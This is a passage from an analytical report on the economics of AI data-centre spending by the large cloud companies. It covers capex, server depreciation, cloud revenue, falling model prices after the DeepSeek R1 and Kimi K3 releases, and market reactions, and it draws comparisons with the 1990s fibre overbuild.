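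Debt limits how long a builder can wait for revenue. If the price stayed at its new level and demand doubled every year, revenue would pass $150 million in the fourth year, but by then the company would have owed $320 million in interest. A company that had built with its own cash could have waited, though it would have earned a poor return. Whether a builder can wait depends on whether interest and other fixed payments fall due before the revenue arrives, and whether it has another business that can cover them. Verizon and SBC had monthly payments from local telephone customers, which Global Crossing lacked.

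Level 3 nearly failed, but survived because Warren Buffett's company and two fund managers invested $500 million in July 2002. It then bought several weaker rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011. Level 3 had been right about the growth of the internet and had outlasted most of the other builders, but when CenturyLink took it over in 2017, a share bought at the peak in 2000 had lost more than 95 percent of its value.

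## AI data-centre spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Unlike most of the companies that laid fibre in the 1990s, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have other businesses to fall back on, and for years those businesses easily covered the cost of their data centres. But in the third quarter of 2026 the four companies' capital spending passed $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and only Microsoft still brought in more cash than it spent.

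### What the four companies are spending

Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who writes the blog Platformonomics, adds up the four companies' spending figures every quarter. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), he puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Plan for 2026 | Operating profit, Q3 2026 |
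|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $220 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | $170 billion | $45.9 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion | $13.0 billion |

The operating profits come from the companies' own results, including those of Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026). Microsoft's growth rate is an estimate from the four companies' combined total. The capex figures for Amazon and Microsoft include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases on credit. Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash alone, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

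The companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans imply at least $200 billion more in the fourth quarter. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital spending across the industry rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

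The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Most of the drop came in a single quarter, since the figure was still $151 billion at the end of June. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29 percent to $168.3 billion over the twelve months, but it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, leaving a $42.4 billion deficit.

Alphabet's free cash flow over the same twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but it was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter and bought back no stock. Part of the deficit came from two unusual items, a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion spent on inventory, mainly to support sales of its TPU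 chips. Without them Alphabet would have come close to breaking even, but it plans another $63 billion to $73 billion of capex in the fourth quarter.

Alphabet has also signed contracts for many years ahead. Rijo found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in its quarterly filing, for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of leases on data centres and energy supplies, under which the lease terms have not yet started. Alphabet has guaranteed another $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment, which it will have to pay only if those companies do not. Much of the $924 billion will appear as capex when the equipment arrives, so adding it to capex would count that spending twice. Spread evenly over six years, the purchase commitments would come to $154 billion a year, compared with operating cash flow of about $180 billion over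 the past twelve months. Customers have contracted to pay Alphabet $567.7 billion.

### What $1 billion of data centre has to earn

Under Wang and Chen's test, a data centre's yearly revenue must cover depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. About 65 percent of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent went to data centres. Alphabet expects servers to last six years and the various parts of a data centre to last between seven and 40 years.

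The table applies that split to $1 billion of spending. It assumes that buildings last 20 years on average and that investors want a 10 percent return.

| First-year charge on $1 billion | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on $650 million of servers | $108 million | $217 million |
| Depreciation on $350 million of buildings | $18 million | $18 million |
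| Cost of capital | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total before running costs | $226 million | $334 million |

The charge is highest in the first year, because the company recovers some of its money each year and then needs a return only on the rest. To recover everything with a 10 percent return from a constant yearly income, it would need about $190 million a year if the servers last six years and $302 million if they last three. By either measure, halving the servers' life raises the revenue needed by about half or more.

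A data centre costs little to run compared with what it costs to build. At the industry's usual estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion for a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, $1 billion buys 20 to 25 megawatts. Electricity for that would cost around $15 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Switching off an idle server therefore saves very little, so the owner has to keep it busy. If customers rent a company's chips for 60 percent of the available hours instead of the 80 percent it expected, it must charge one-third more per hour to earn the same amount. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, compares AI servers with expensive factory machinery, which loses money whenever it stands idle.

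One year's spending of $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' plans, creates a first-year charge of about $165 billion if servers last six years, or $244 billion if they last three. The Microsoft researchers cite an estimate that AI accounts for about 75 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending, which would put the AI share of the charge at $124 billion or $183 billion. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

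Very little of this spending has reached the companies' reported profits yet. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49 percent from a year earlier but only a sixth of its capex. Under the table's assumptions, each quarter of spending at the current rate adds about $1.6 billion to quarterly depreciation once the equipment is in use. After four more quarters, the quarterly charge would be about $6.5 billion higher, minus any depreciation that ends on older equipment.

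### The dispute over how long servers last

Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years. Although their machines are similar, Meta lengthened the estimated useful life of its servers to five and a half years in 2025, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the true useful life of AI chips and servers was two or three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, now releases a new generation about once a year, each doing much more work for the same electricity. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked about the previous generation,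 called Hopper, that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

The best-known Hopper chip, the H100, reached customers in late 2022. During the 2023 shortage, some customers paid as much as $8 an hour to rent one. Prices then fell steeply, and in June 2025 Amazon cut its prices for several types of Nvidia chip by up to 45 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year H100 contract at about $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026 the price had risen to about $2.35, because AI companies were short of computing power of every kind. Amazon had already raised some prices for reserved AI chips by about 15 percent that January.

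Suppose an H100 cost $45,000, including its share of the server, network and building, and costs $2,500 a year to run. If customers rent it 80 percent of the time at $2.35 an hour, it earns about $16,500 a year before running costs and recovers the $45,000 in a little over three years. At $1.70 an hour, that takes almost five years. Neither payback period includes a return for investors.

Other evidence also favours a longer life for AI chips. A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said that when the first contract for a batch of H100s ended, it rented them out again at within 5 percent of the original price. Both companies benefit if chips are thought to last longer, but H100 rental prices were also rising more than three years after the chips went on sale, which is hard to reconcile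 with a working life of two or three years.

However, all of this evidence comes from a period of shortage, when there is demand even for old chips. Fibre prices collapsed once supply exceeded demand, and nobody has yet seen the rental market for AI chips in a surplus.

How long owners keep old chips also depends on whether chips or electricity are scarce. If chips are scarce, an owner keeps every old one running. If electricity is scarce, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use better. For example, if a hall's old servers earn $10 million a year and new ones costing $30 million would earn $25 million with the same power supply, the extra $15 million a year would cover the purchase in two years. A sensible owner would then replace the old servers even though they still work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in late 2025 that his problem was now a lack of powered buildings to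 put chips in, rather than a lack of chips. He also said he did not want to buy too much of any one generation and be left with four or five years of depreciation on it.

Long contracts can move the risk of falling prices to the customer. A cloud company that has rented out its servers for five years at a fixed price keeps earning the same rent if market prices fall in the third year, as long as the customer can keep paying.

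### Cloud revenue against the cost

The three companies that rent out computing power are growing very quickly.

| Cloud business | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Operating margin | Contracted backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | not published | $677 billion (all business customers) |
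| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 36% | $568 billion (all of Alphabet) |

AWS grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (Bao, 2026) reports from Amazon's earnings call that AWS's backlog of signed contracts more than doubled in a year and equals about three years of revenue at the current rate. Long-distance fibre companies in the 1990s, by contrast, relied far more on traffic forecasts than on signed contracts. Microsoft's backlog grew by 73 percent, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release, but new business orders fell by 12 percent in the quarter. 格隆汇 attributes the fall to an unusually large Azure order a year earlier.

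Lack of capacity is limiting revenue. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers took the capacity almost as fast. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum. Microsoft spent less than planned in the quarter only because other companies were late delivering capacity it had arranged to use. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Alphabet has been renting extra capacity from other cloud companies, which costs more than using its own.

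The cloud businesses of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together brought in about $39 billion more revenue in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. The three companies plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. On the earlier assumptions, that creates a first-year charge of $133 billion before running costs if servers last six years, and $197 billion if they last three. By this rough calculation, the new revenue exceeds the first figure by about $24 billion and falls about $40 billion short of the second.

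The comparison makes the companies look worse in some ways, because much of the equipment they bought in 2026 has not started earning money, and some of it serves Google Search or Amazon's warehouses and produces no cloud revenue. It also makes them look better in others, because part of the growth came from ordinary cloud services and from sales of complete TPU systems, which have their own manufacturing costs. The result is close enough that it depends on how long the servers last.

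Profit is a second measure of the return on this spending. AWS's quarterly operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, or by about $25 billion annualized. That is 12 percent of the $210.7 billion that Amazon spent on property and equipment over the past twelve months, or about 10 percent after tax, which is roughly the cost of capital. If the extra profit came mainly from the $115.9 billion Amazon spent the year before, the return before tax was 22 percent. The same calculation for Google Cloud gives 19 percent before tax on Alphabet's latest twelve months of capex. These figures approximate the return on invested capital, since neither company publishes how much capital its cloud business uses. They also depend on the companies' estimates of server life, because a shorter life would raise depreciation and reduce profit.

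*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a January 2026 paper by Bank of Italy economists, found that new AI data centres would pay back their cost quickly at the prices and rates of use of the time, and that yearly revenue could become comparable to the investment. However, the calculation holds prices and use constant, and the paper lists uncertain demand as a medium-term risk.

### How much the final customers would have to pay

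Estimates of the revenue needed from AI are often much larger than the charge on the data centres. In 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia put the revenue needed at $600 billion a year. He doubled Nvidia's yearly sales to allow for the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled the result because the companies that rent the chips need a gross margin of about 50 percent. JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion a year to earn a 10 percent return on its investment through 2030. The consulting firm Bain estimated that it would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and expected it to fall $800 billion short.

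The second doubling in Cahn's method explains much of the difference. If cloud companies must collect $165 billion from AI companies, and the AI companies have a 50% gross margin, the AI companies' customers have to spend $330 billion. The cloud companies can meet their target for a while even if those customers spend less, as long as investors cover the AI companies' losses. Cloud revenue is therefore an early but incomplete sign of demand.

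Large companies outside the technology industry have been slow to make extensive use of AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade what those firms wrote about AI in their annual reports, where the law forbids materially false statements. In 2025, 11 percent had built AI deeply into their business, another 10 percent were using it in production, and 18 percent reported no use of AI. The first two groups together made up 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of the deep adopters. The companies that had adopted AI most deeply reported higher profit margins, but the paper found no link between adoption and revenue per employee.

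That leaves a very large number of potential customers, which supports the case for building data centres. But many of the heaviest users so far also sell technology, and these figures predate the office agents of 2026.

### Why the companies keep building

Pichai told analysts in 2024 that for Google the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

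Suppose a company invests $200 billion in a data centre and earns $10 billion a year from it. That 5 percent return is below the 10 percent its investors want, so the project is a mistake judged by itself. But if the company would have lost $15 billion a year from its old business by not investing, the benefit is $25 billion a year, or 12.5 percent. The same reasoning applies to Davies's monopolist. It justifies the investment only if the spending protects the old business, and nobody outside the company can observe the avoided loss. A manager could use this argument to defend almost any project.

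Amazon justifies its spending by pointing to new revenue. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue within five to ten years. AWS would have to grow about 18 percent a year to get there in ten years, or 40 percent a year to get there in five. Jassy told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it waited.

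Buildings and grid connections would keep their value in a slump because they last for decades and can be used for later generations of chips. Servers do not last long enough to sit unused until demand grows, the way dark fibre did. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter went on short-lived equipment, a larger share than at Alphabet, so Microsoft has to earn back a given amount of spending sooner.

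### Reasons to expect a surplus

Every data-centre builder reports that its capacity is full, and all are adding more. Investors could have spotted the overbuilding of fibre networks by comparing total planned capacity with an independent forecast of demand. The same check is harder for AI data centres because no independent forecaster can see how much of the demand comes from a few AI labs that depend on outside funding.

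Better software can also increase capacity without new construction, as better equipment did for fibre. A request to read an entire code repository needs far more memory than a short question, and it slows down short requests on the same machine. The Microsoft researchers tested sending short, medium and long requests to separate groups of servers, using one peak hour of real traffic in one region. The servers for short requests could then handle 14 times as many requests at once as those for long ones, and the whole load needed about half as many chips.

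Microsoft told analysts in October that its engineers had used similar efficiency gains to free computing power for customers. A cloud company can sell that capacity during a shortage, but in a surplus the same gains would add to the excess. The price of AI output is also falling, as the price of fibre capacity did.

### The business that pays at each company

AWS earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter, and AI has so far increased AWS's profit. But AWS's capex was $51.1 billion, so it needs money from elsewhere, and Amazon's retail business is less safe than its size suggests. The two retail segments earned $10.3 billion. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports advertising sales of $19.6 billion, mostly from sellers who pay for a better place in Amazon's search results. If Amazon keeps half of that as profit,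 advertising produces nearly all of the retail segments' profit. If shopping agents ignored those advertisements, Amazon would still deliver the parcels but earn much less.

Advertising grew by 11 percent, less than analysts had expected. Some of the weakness is due to the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's yearly sale, which the company held in most large countries in the second quarter this year and in the third quarter last year. It is too early to blame AI agents for the shortfall.

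Alphabet depends on Google Services, the segment that includes Search and YouTube. The segment earned $39.2 billion in the third quarter, $12.2 billion less than the company's capex. Search growth had slowed, partly because AI Mode earns less per query. The cloud business is becoming a second source of money, and fees from cloud customers that compete with Search are helping Alphabet pay to defend it.

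Microsoft is better protected. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide between the biggest spenders, with Microsoft on the stronger side. Its exposed business is Microsoft 365, where revenue from business customers grew by 17 percent but growth in the number of seats slowed from 7 to 5 percent, according to 格隆汇. Revenue per seat must have risen by about 11 percent, through higher prices and extras such as Copilot. A company can raise revenue this way for a long time, but if AI agents reduced the number of office workers, the effect would appear first in the number of seats. Seat growth has already slowed, though weak hiring or other causes could also explain that.

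Microsoft's sales of devices and of Windows through PC makers fell by 22 percent. A year earlier, customers had been replacing computers because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

Of the four companies, Meta depends most on a single business. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), and Meta has no large cloud business that rents computing power to other companies for AI. But its advertising business shows no sign of displacement. Advertising revenue grew by 26 percent, faster than at any of the other three, as Meta showed 10 percent more advertisements and charged 14 percent more for each.

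Meta's profit is falling because its costs rose by 68 percent. Its operating margin halved from 40 to 20 percent in a year, though Gerut (2026) notes in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that both AI and billions of dollars in legal settlements contributed. Meta says its Muse assistant needs a lot of computing power, and it expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year. Until then, each new user adds to the costs that advertising has to cover.

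### How far profit could fall

Only Microsoft can now pay for its data-centre spending out of current cash flow, so any loss of profit would force the other three to borrow more, raise more from shareholders or cut spending further. The table shows what would happen if each company lost 10 percent of the revenue that AI threatens most and could not reduce its costs.

| Company | Threatened business | Its revenue, Q3 2026 | Fall in the company's operating profit | Latest free cash flow |
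|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Advertising in its shop | $19.6 billion | 7% | –$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | Search | $63.4 billion | 16% | –$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | Business software and services other than Azure | $43.6 billion | 9% | Positive |
| Meta | Advertising | $63.1 billion | 49% | –$2.1 billion in the quarter |

The figures are upper limits for a 10 percent loss. Google, for instance, pays part of its search revenue to partners such as Apple, and those payments would fall too. Microsoft's $43.6 billion includes products that AI hardly threatens, such as software for companies' own servers. Meta's percentage would be about 24 if its operating margin were still 40 percent, but it would still lose by far the largest share of its profit.

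Over the past twelve months, Alphabet had 11 percent of its operating cash flow left after capital spending. Amazon's capital spending was 25 percent higher than its operating cash flow, so it would have needed to cut that spending by 20 percent to cover it from operations. Meta brought in about $33 billion in the third quarter and plans to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth, so it will probably need at least $15 billion from savings or lenders even if its advertising does well. Microsoft and Meta together had free cash flow of about $85 billion over the twelve months, most of it probably Microsoft's. Microsoft also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter, and it could cut such payments if it needed the cash.

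A deficit is much less dangerous for these companies than it was for Global Crossing. If Alphabet borrowed $50 billion a year for five years at 5 percent, by the end it would owe $12.5 billion a year in interest, about 8 percent of its current operating profit. It could afford that even if Search shrank slowly. It would have more difficulty if Search profit fell during a surplus of computing power. Alphabet would then earn less from both businesses while paying more interest and still having to pay for several years of purchases it had already agreed to make.

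Cutting capex would save cash quickly, but it would also stop most of the growth in the cloud business, which cannot sell capacity it has not built. Alphabet and Amazon would give up their best protection against losses elsewhere. Meta has no cloud business to protect and has cut capex before. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022, and it spent about $28 billion on capex in 2023 after first planning $34 billion to $39 billion. This time it has also promised to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana, with payments due to start in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald puts their expected cost at $41 billion.

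## Cheaper models: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Many fibre companies failed because prices fell faster than traffic grew, and the price of AI is also falling fast. If a cheap model can do most of the work, customers may never pay enough to cover the cost of the hyperscalers' data centres. This possibility alarmed investors in January 2025 and July 2026, each time because a Chinese company had released a model nearly as good as the best American ones.

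### What the two models cost

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. It was an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone could run a copy on rented chips, so no seller could charge much more for R1 than the chips cost to rent.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and promised to make open-weight. K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

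| Model | Date | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 | |
| OpenAI o1-preview | January 2025 | $15.00 | $60.00 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | $3.00 | $15.00 | |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
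| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

R1 cost less than a twentieth as much to use as OpenAI's comparable model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing to train the base model and $294,000 on a later stage of training. Stanford estimated that training earlier American models cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted it.

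According to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), Moonshot said K3 rivalled the best American models at a fraction of the cost. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to complete the tests, so it cost only 29 percent less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol and cost almost four times as much as the slightly weaker Grok 4.5. It was also less than half as fast as the two models ranked above it. R1 is therefore the better test of the effects of a collapse in price.

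### How share prices reacted

Investors reacted to R1 after a week, once they had seen how many people were using it and read independent analyses, but they reacted to K3 immediately. Taboga measures share prices over one trading day for R1, from the close on 24 January 2025 to the close on 27 January, and over two for K3, from 15 to 17 July 2026.

| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
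| Nasdaq 100 index | –3.0% | –3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | –9.1% | –5.8% |
| Nvidia | –17.0% | –4.6% |
| Alphabet | –4.2% | –6.5% |
| Microsoft | –2.1% | –0.5% |
| Amazon | 0.2% | –3.0% |
| Meta | 1.9% | –5.2% |
| Anthropic (futures) | | –1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | | –5.0% |
| Alibaba | 2.9% | –0.7% |
| Tencent | 1.4% | –1.3% |
| MiniMax | | –17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | | –35.1% |

The Nasdaq fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia's shares fell after R1 because, if the model really had cost so little to train and run, the industry had ordered too many of Nvidia's chips. Shares in Amazon and Meta, which buy those chips, rose slightly. K3 was released without a similar claim about training costs. It mainly gave customers another good model at roughly the going price, and two Chinese AI labs that sold similar models, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost the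 most.

Taboga does not attribute these figures to the releases alone. Companies were reporting their results in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were already selling chip shares and the United States and Iran had resumed fighting. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the chip index fell about 10 percent over the whole week. More than a third of that fall therefore preceded K3's release.

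An analyst at the trading firm IG estimated that K3 had cut the value of OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion. That estimate does not fit falls of 5 and 2 percent unless the two labs had been worth more than $6 trillion together.

American technology shares recovered from the shock of January 2025 after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced large new investments. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

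### Why diversified companies fell less

Alibaba and Tencent also have large AI labs that publish open-weight models, yet their shares barely moved when Zhipu's fell by a third. Taboga explains this with Teece's concept of complementary assets. Besides a model, customers need software that connects it to their files, enough servers to answer quickly, and a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Alibaba and Tencent had all of these and millions of existing customers, and rivals could not get any of this from K3's weights.

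Some of the difference can be explained more simply by how much of each company's value comes from AI models. If they make up 5 percent of a conglomerate's value and lose a third of their worth, its shares fall by less than 2 percent. A small fall therefore doesn't prove that the conglomerate's models were safer from competition than Zhipu's. Zhipu had also owned the highest-ranked open-weight model until K3 overtook it.

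The American figures fit Taboga's explanation less well. Alphabet and Meta are more diversified than an AI lab, but their shares fell more than the futures on Anthropic and OpenAI. Those futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders can set the price, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

### How much use must grow

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's research on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are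 an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Suppose a data centre answers 1 million questions a day at 1 cent each, which brings in $10,000. If the price falls 13-fold, it must answer 13 million questions a day to earn the same. It would earn about $7,700 from 10 million questions and about $15,400 from 20 million.

Who loses money if use grows too slowly depends on why prices fell. If better software lets the same servers answer 13 times as many questions, a tenfold rise in use leaves almost a quarter of the servers idle, and their owner loses revenue. If prices fell only because AI companies accepted lower profits, the same rise in use would give the servers ten times as much work, and the AI companies would bear the loss.

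Owners are also adding servers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If each server could do 13 times as much work, use would have to grow 34-fold to keep the larger fleet busy. The 34-fold figure is an upper limit, because part of the price fall comes from the new chips.

The table compares this requirement with reported growth in tokens. Taboga's figures come from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models. The Google figure, from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, covers tokens that customers' own programs send to Google's models.

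| Tokens processed | Period | Growth | Growth needed if prices fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models on OpenRouter | January 2025 to July 2026 | 109-fold | 47-fold |
| Closed models of four US labs on OpenRouter | January 2025 to July 2026 | 39-fold | 47-fold |
| Google's models, used through other software | One quarter of 2026 | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |

If this measure is right, Google's revenue from AI models fell by about a quarter in three months. Alphabet does not publish that revenue, but Google Cloud's total sales doubled in a year, which would be hard if its main source of growth were shrinking so fast.

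The likely explanation is that most customers move to better models, which cost much more, instead of buying last year's quality at this year's price. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens in July 2026. It would have cost about $1.30 if OpenAI's price had fallen 13-fold a year from $60 in January 2025. The price of Anthropic's best model rose from $15 to $50 over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running the most advanced models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, partly because they use more tokens to reason. The 13-fold fall therefore overstates the danger to revenue as long as customers want the newest models.

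Data-centre owners' earnings per chip have held up too. The rent for an H100 chip rose by 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the price of a given level of AI performance would have fallen by about two-thirds at Epoch's rate. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3-fold a year at OpenAI. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same effect in 1865, observing that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

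Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so cheaper AI has not stranded data centres so far. But some of the labs' spending comes from investors, and use cannot keep multiplying at this rate indefinitely. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could work more hours than all American office professionals do now. Companies would have to find and pay for that much work before the servers wear out or become obsolete.

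### Whether the AI labs can be displaced in turn

The newcomers Anthropic and OpenAI might take business from Google and Microsoft, but could themselves lose business to open-weight models. The share of tokens on OpenRouter processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, although the number of tokens they processed rose 39-fold.

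Their share of spending fell much less than their share of tokens. In mid-2025 closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, closed-model companies with 23 percent of the tokens would still collect about 70 percent of the spending, down from 93 percent when they had 64 percent of the tokens. Developers can switch models more easily than most customers, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how quickly the labs are losing market share elsewhere.

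Nolan (2026) reports that large companies are becoming more open to Chinese models because they are cheaper and easier to adapt and control. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. The delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for simpler ones. If many companies divide their work this way, the American labs will keep the most valuable tasks but will have to keep improving their models, because tasks that need the best model this year will not need it next year.

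Their lead is short. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Moonshot released K3 ten weeks later. K3 came close to the best models on general tests, but this does not show that it had caught up in hacking. Anthropic responded within days by releasing Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

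Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later, so a lab has only a few months to charge a premium for each advance. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading labs are cutting the cost of older abilities themselves. These cuts help the labs keep customers, but they earn less for each task.

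Open-weight companies also have weaknesses, including far less computing power than rivals such as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it did not have enough servers. Moonshot's yearly revenue was about $300 million in June 2026. Stanford HAI, a research institute, considers the long-term prospects of Chinese open-weight businesses uncertain.

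The developers of cheaper models may also depend on the labs they are trying to catch up with, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

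Taboga expects distillation to work less well for long tasks. If a copy has a 1 percent chance of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, it will depart at least once in about 10 percent of ten-step tasks and 63 percent of hundred-step tasks. One departure can spoil the rest of the task, because the copy has seen few examples of how to recover. Labs can also hide their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. Nobody yet knows whether these obstacles will protect the labs' lead.

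### Who gains if models become interchangeable

Customers would gain most. If several models did a job equally well, competition would push the price towards the cost of running them, and the labs would struggle to recover their training costs. Software companies such as Salesforce would pay less for the AI in their own agents, and Google could answer questions in AI Mode more cheaply.

Taboga expects profit to move to companies that control something else customers need, as it did when free, open-source software spread in the 1990s. Microsoft first opposed the free operating system Linux and now earns money by running it for customers on Azure. Amazon built cloud services around free database software that it did not own. American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have begun to follow this strategy by releasing open-weight models. Nvidia benefits whichever model runs on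 its chips.

The outcome would be mixed for the hyperscalers. A customer who replaces Claude with a copy of Kimi running on Amazon's servers still pays Amazon for computing. But the hyperscalers' stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would lose value, and labs with thinner profit margins would find it harder to pay for the computing power they have already agreed to buy.

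## Oracle, OpenAI and data centres built on borrowed money

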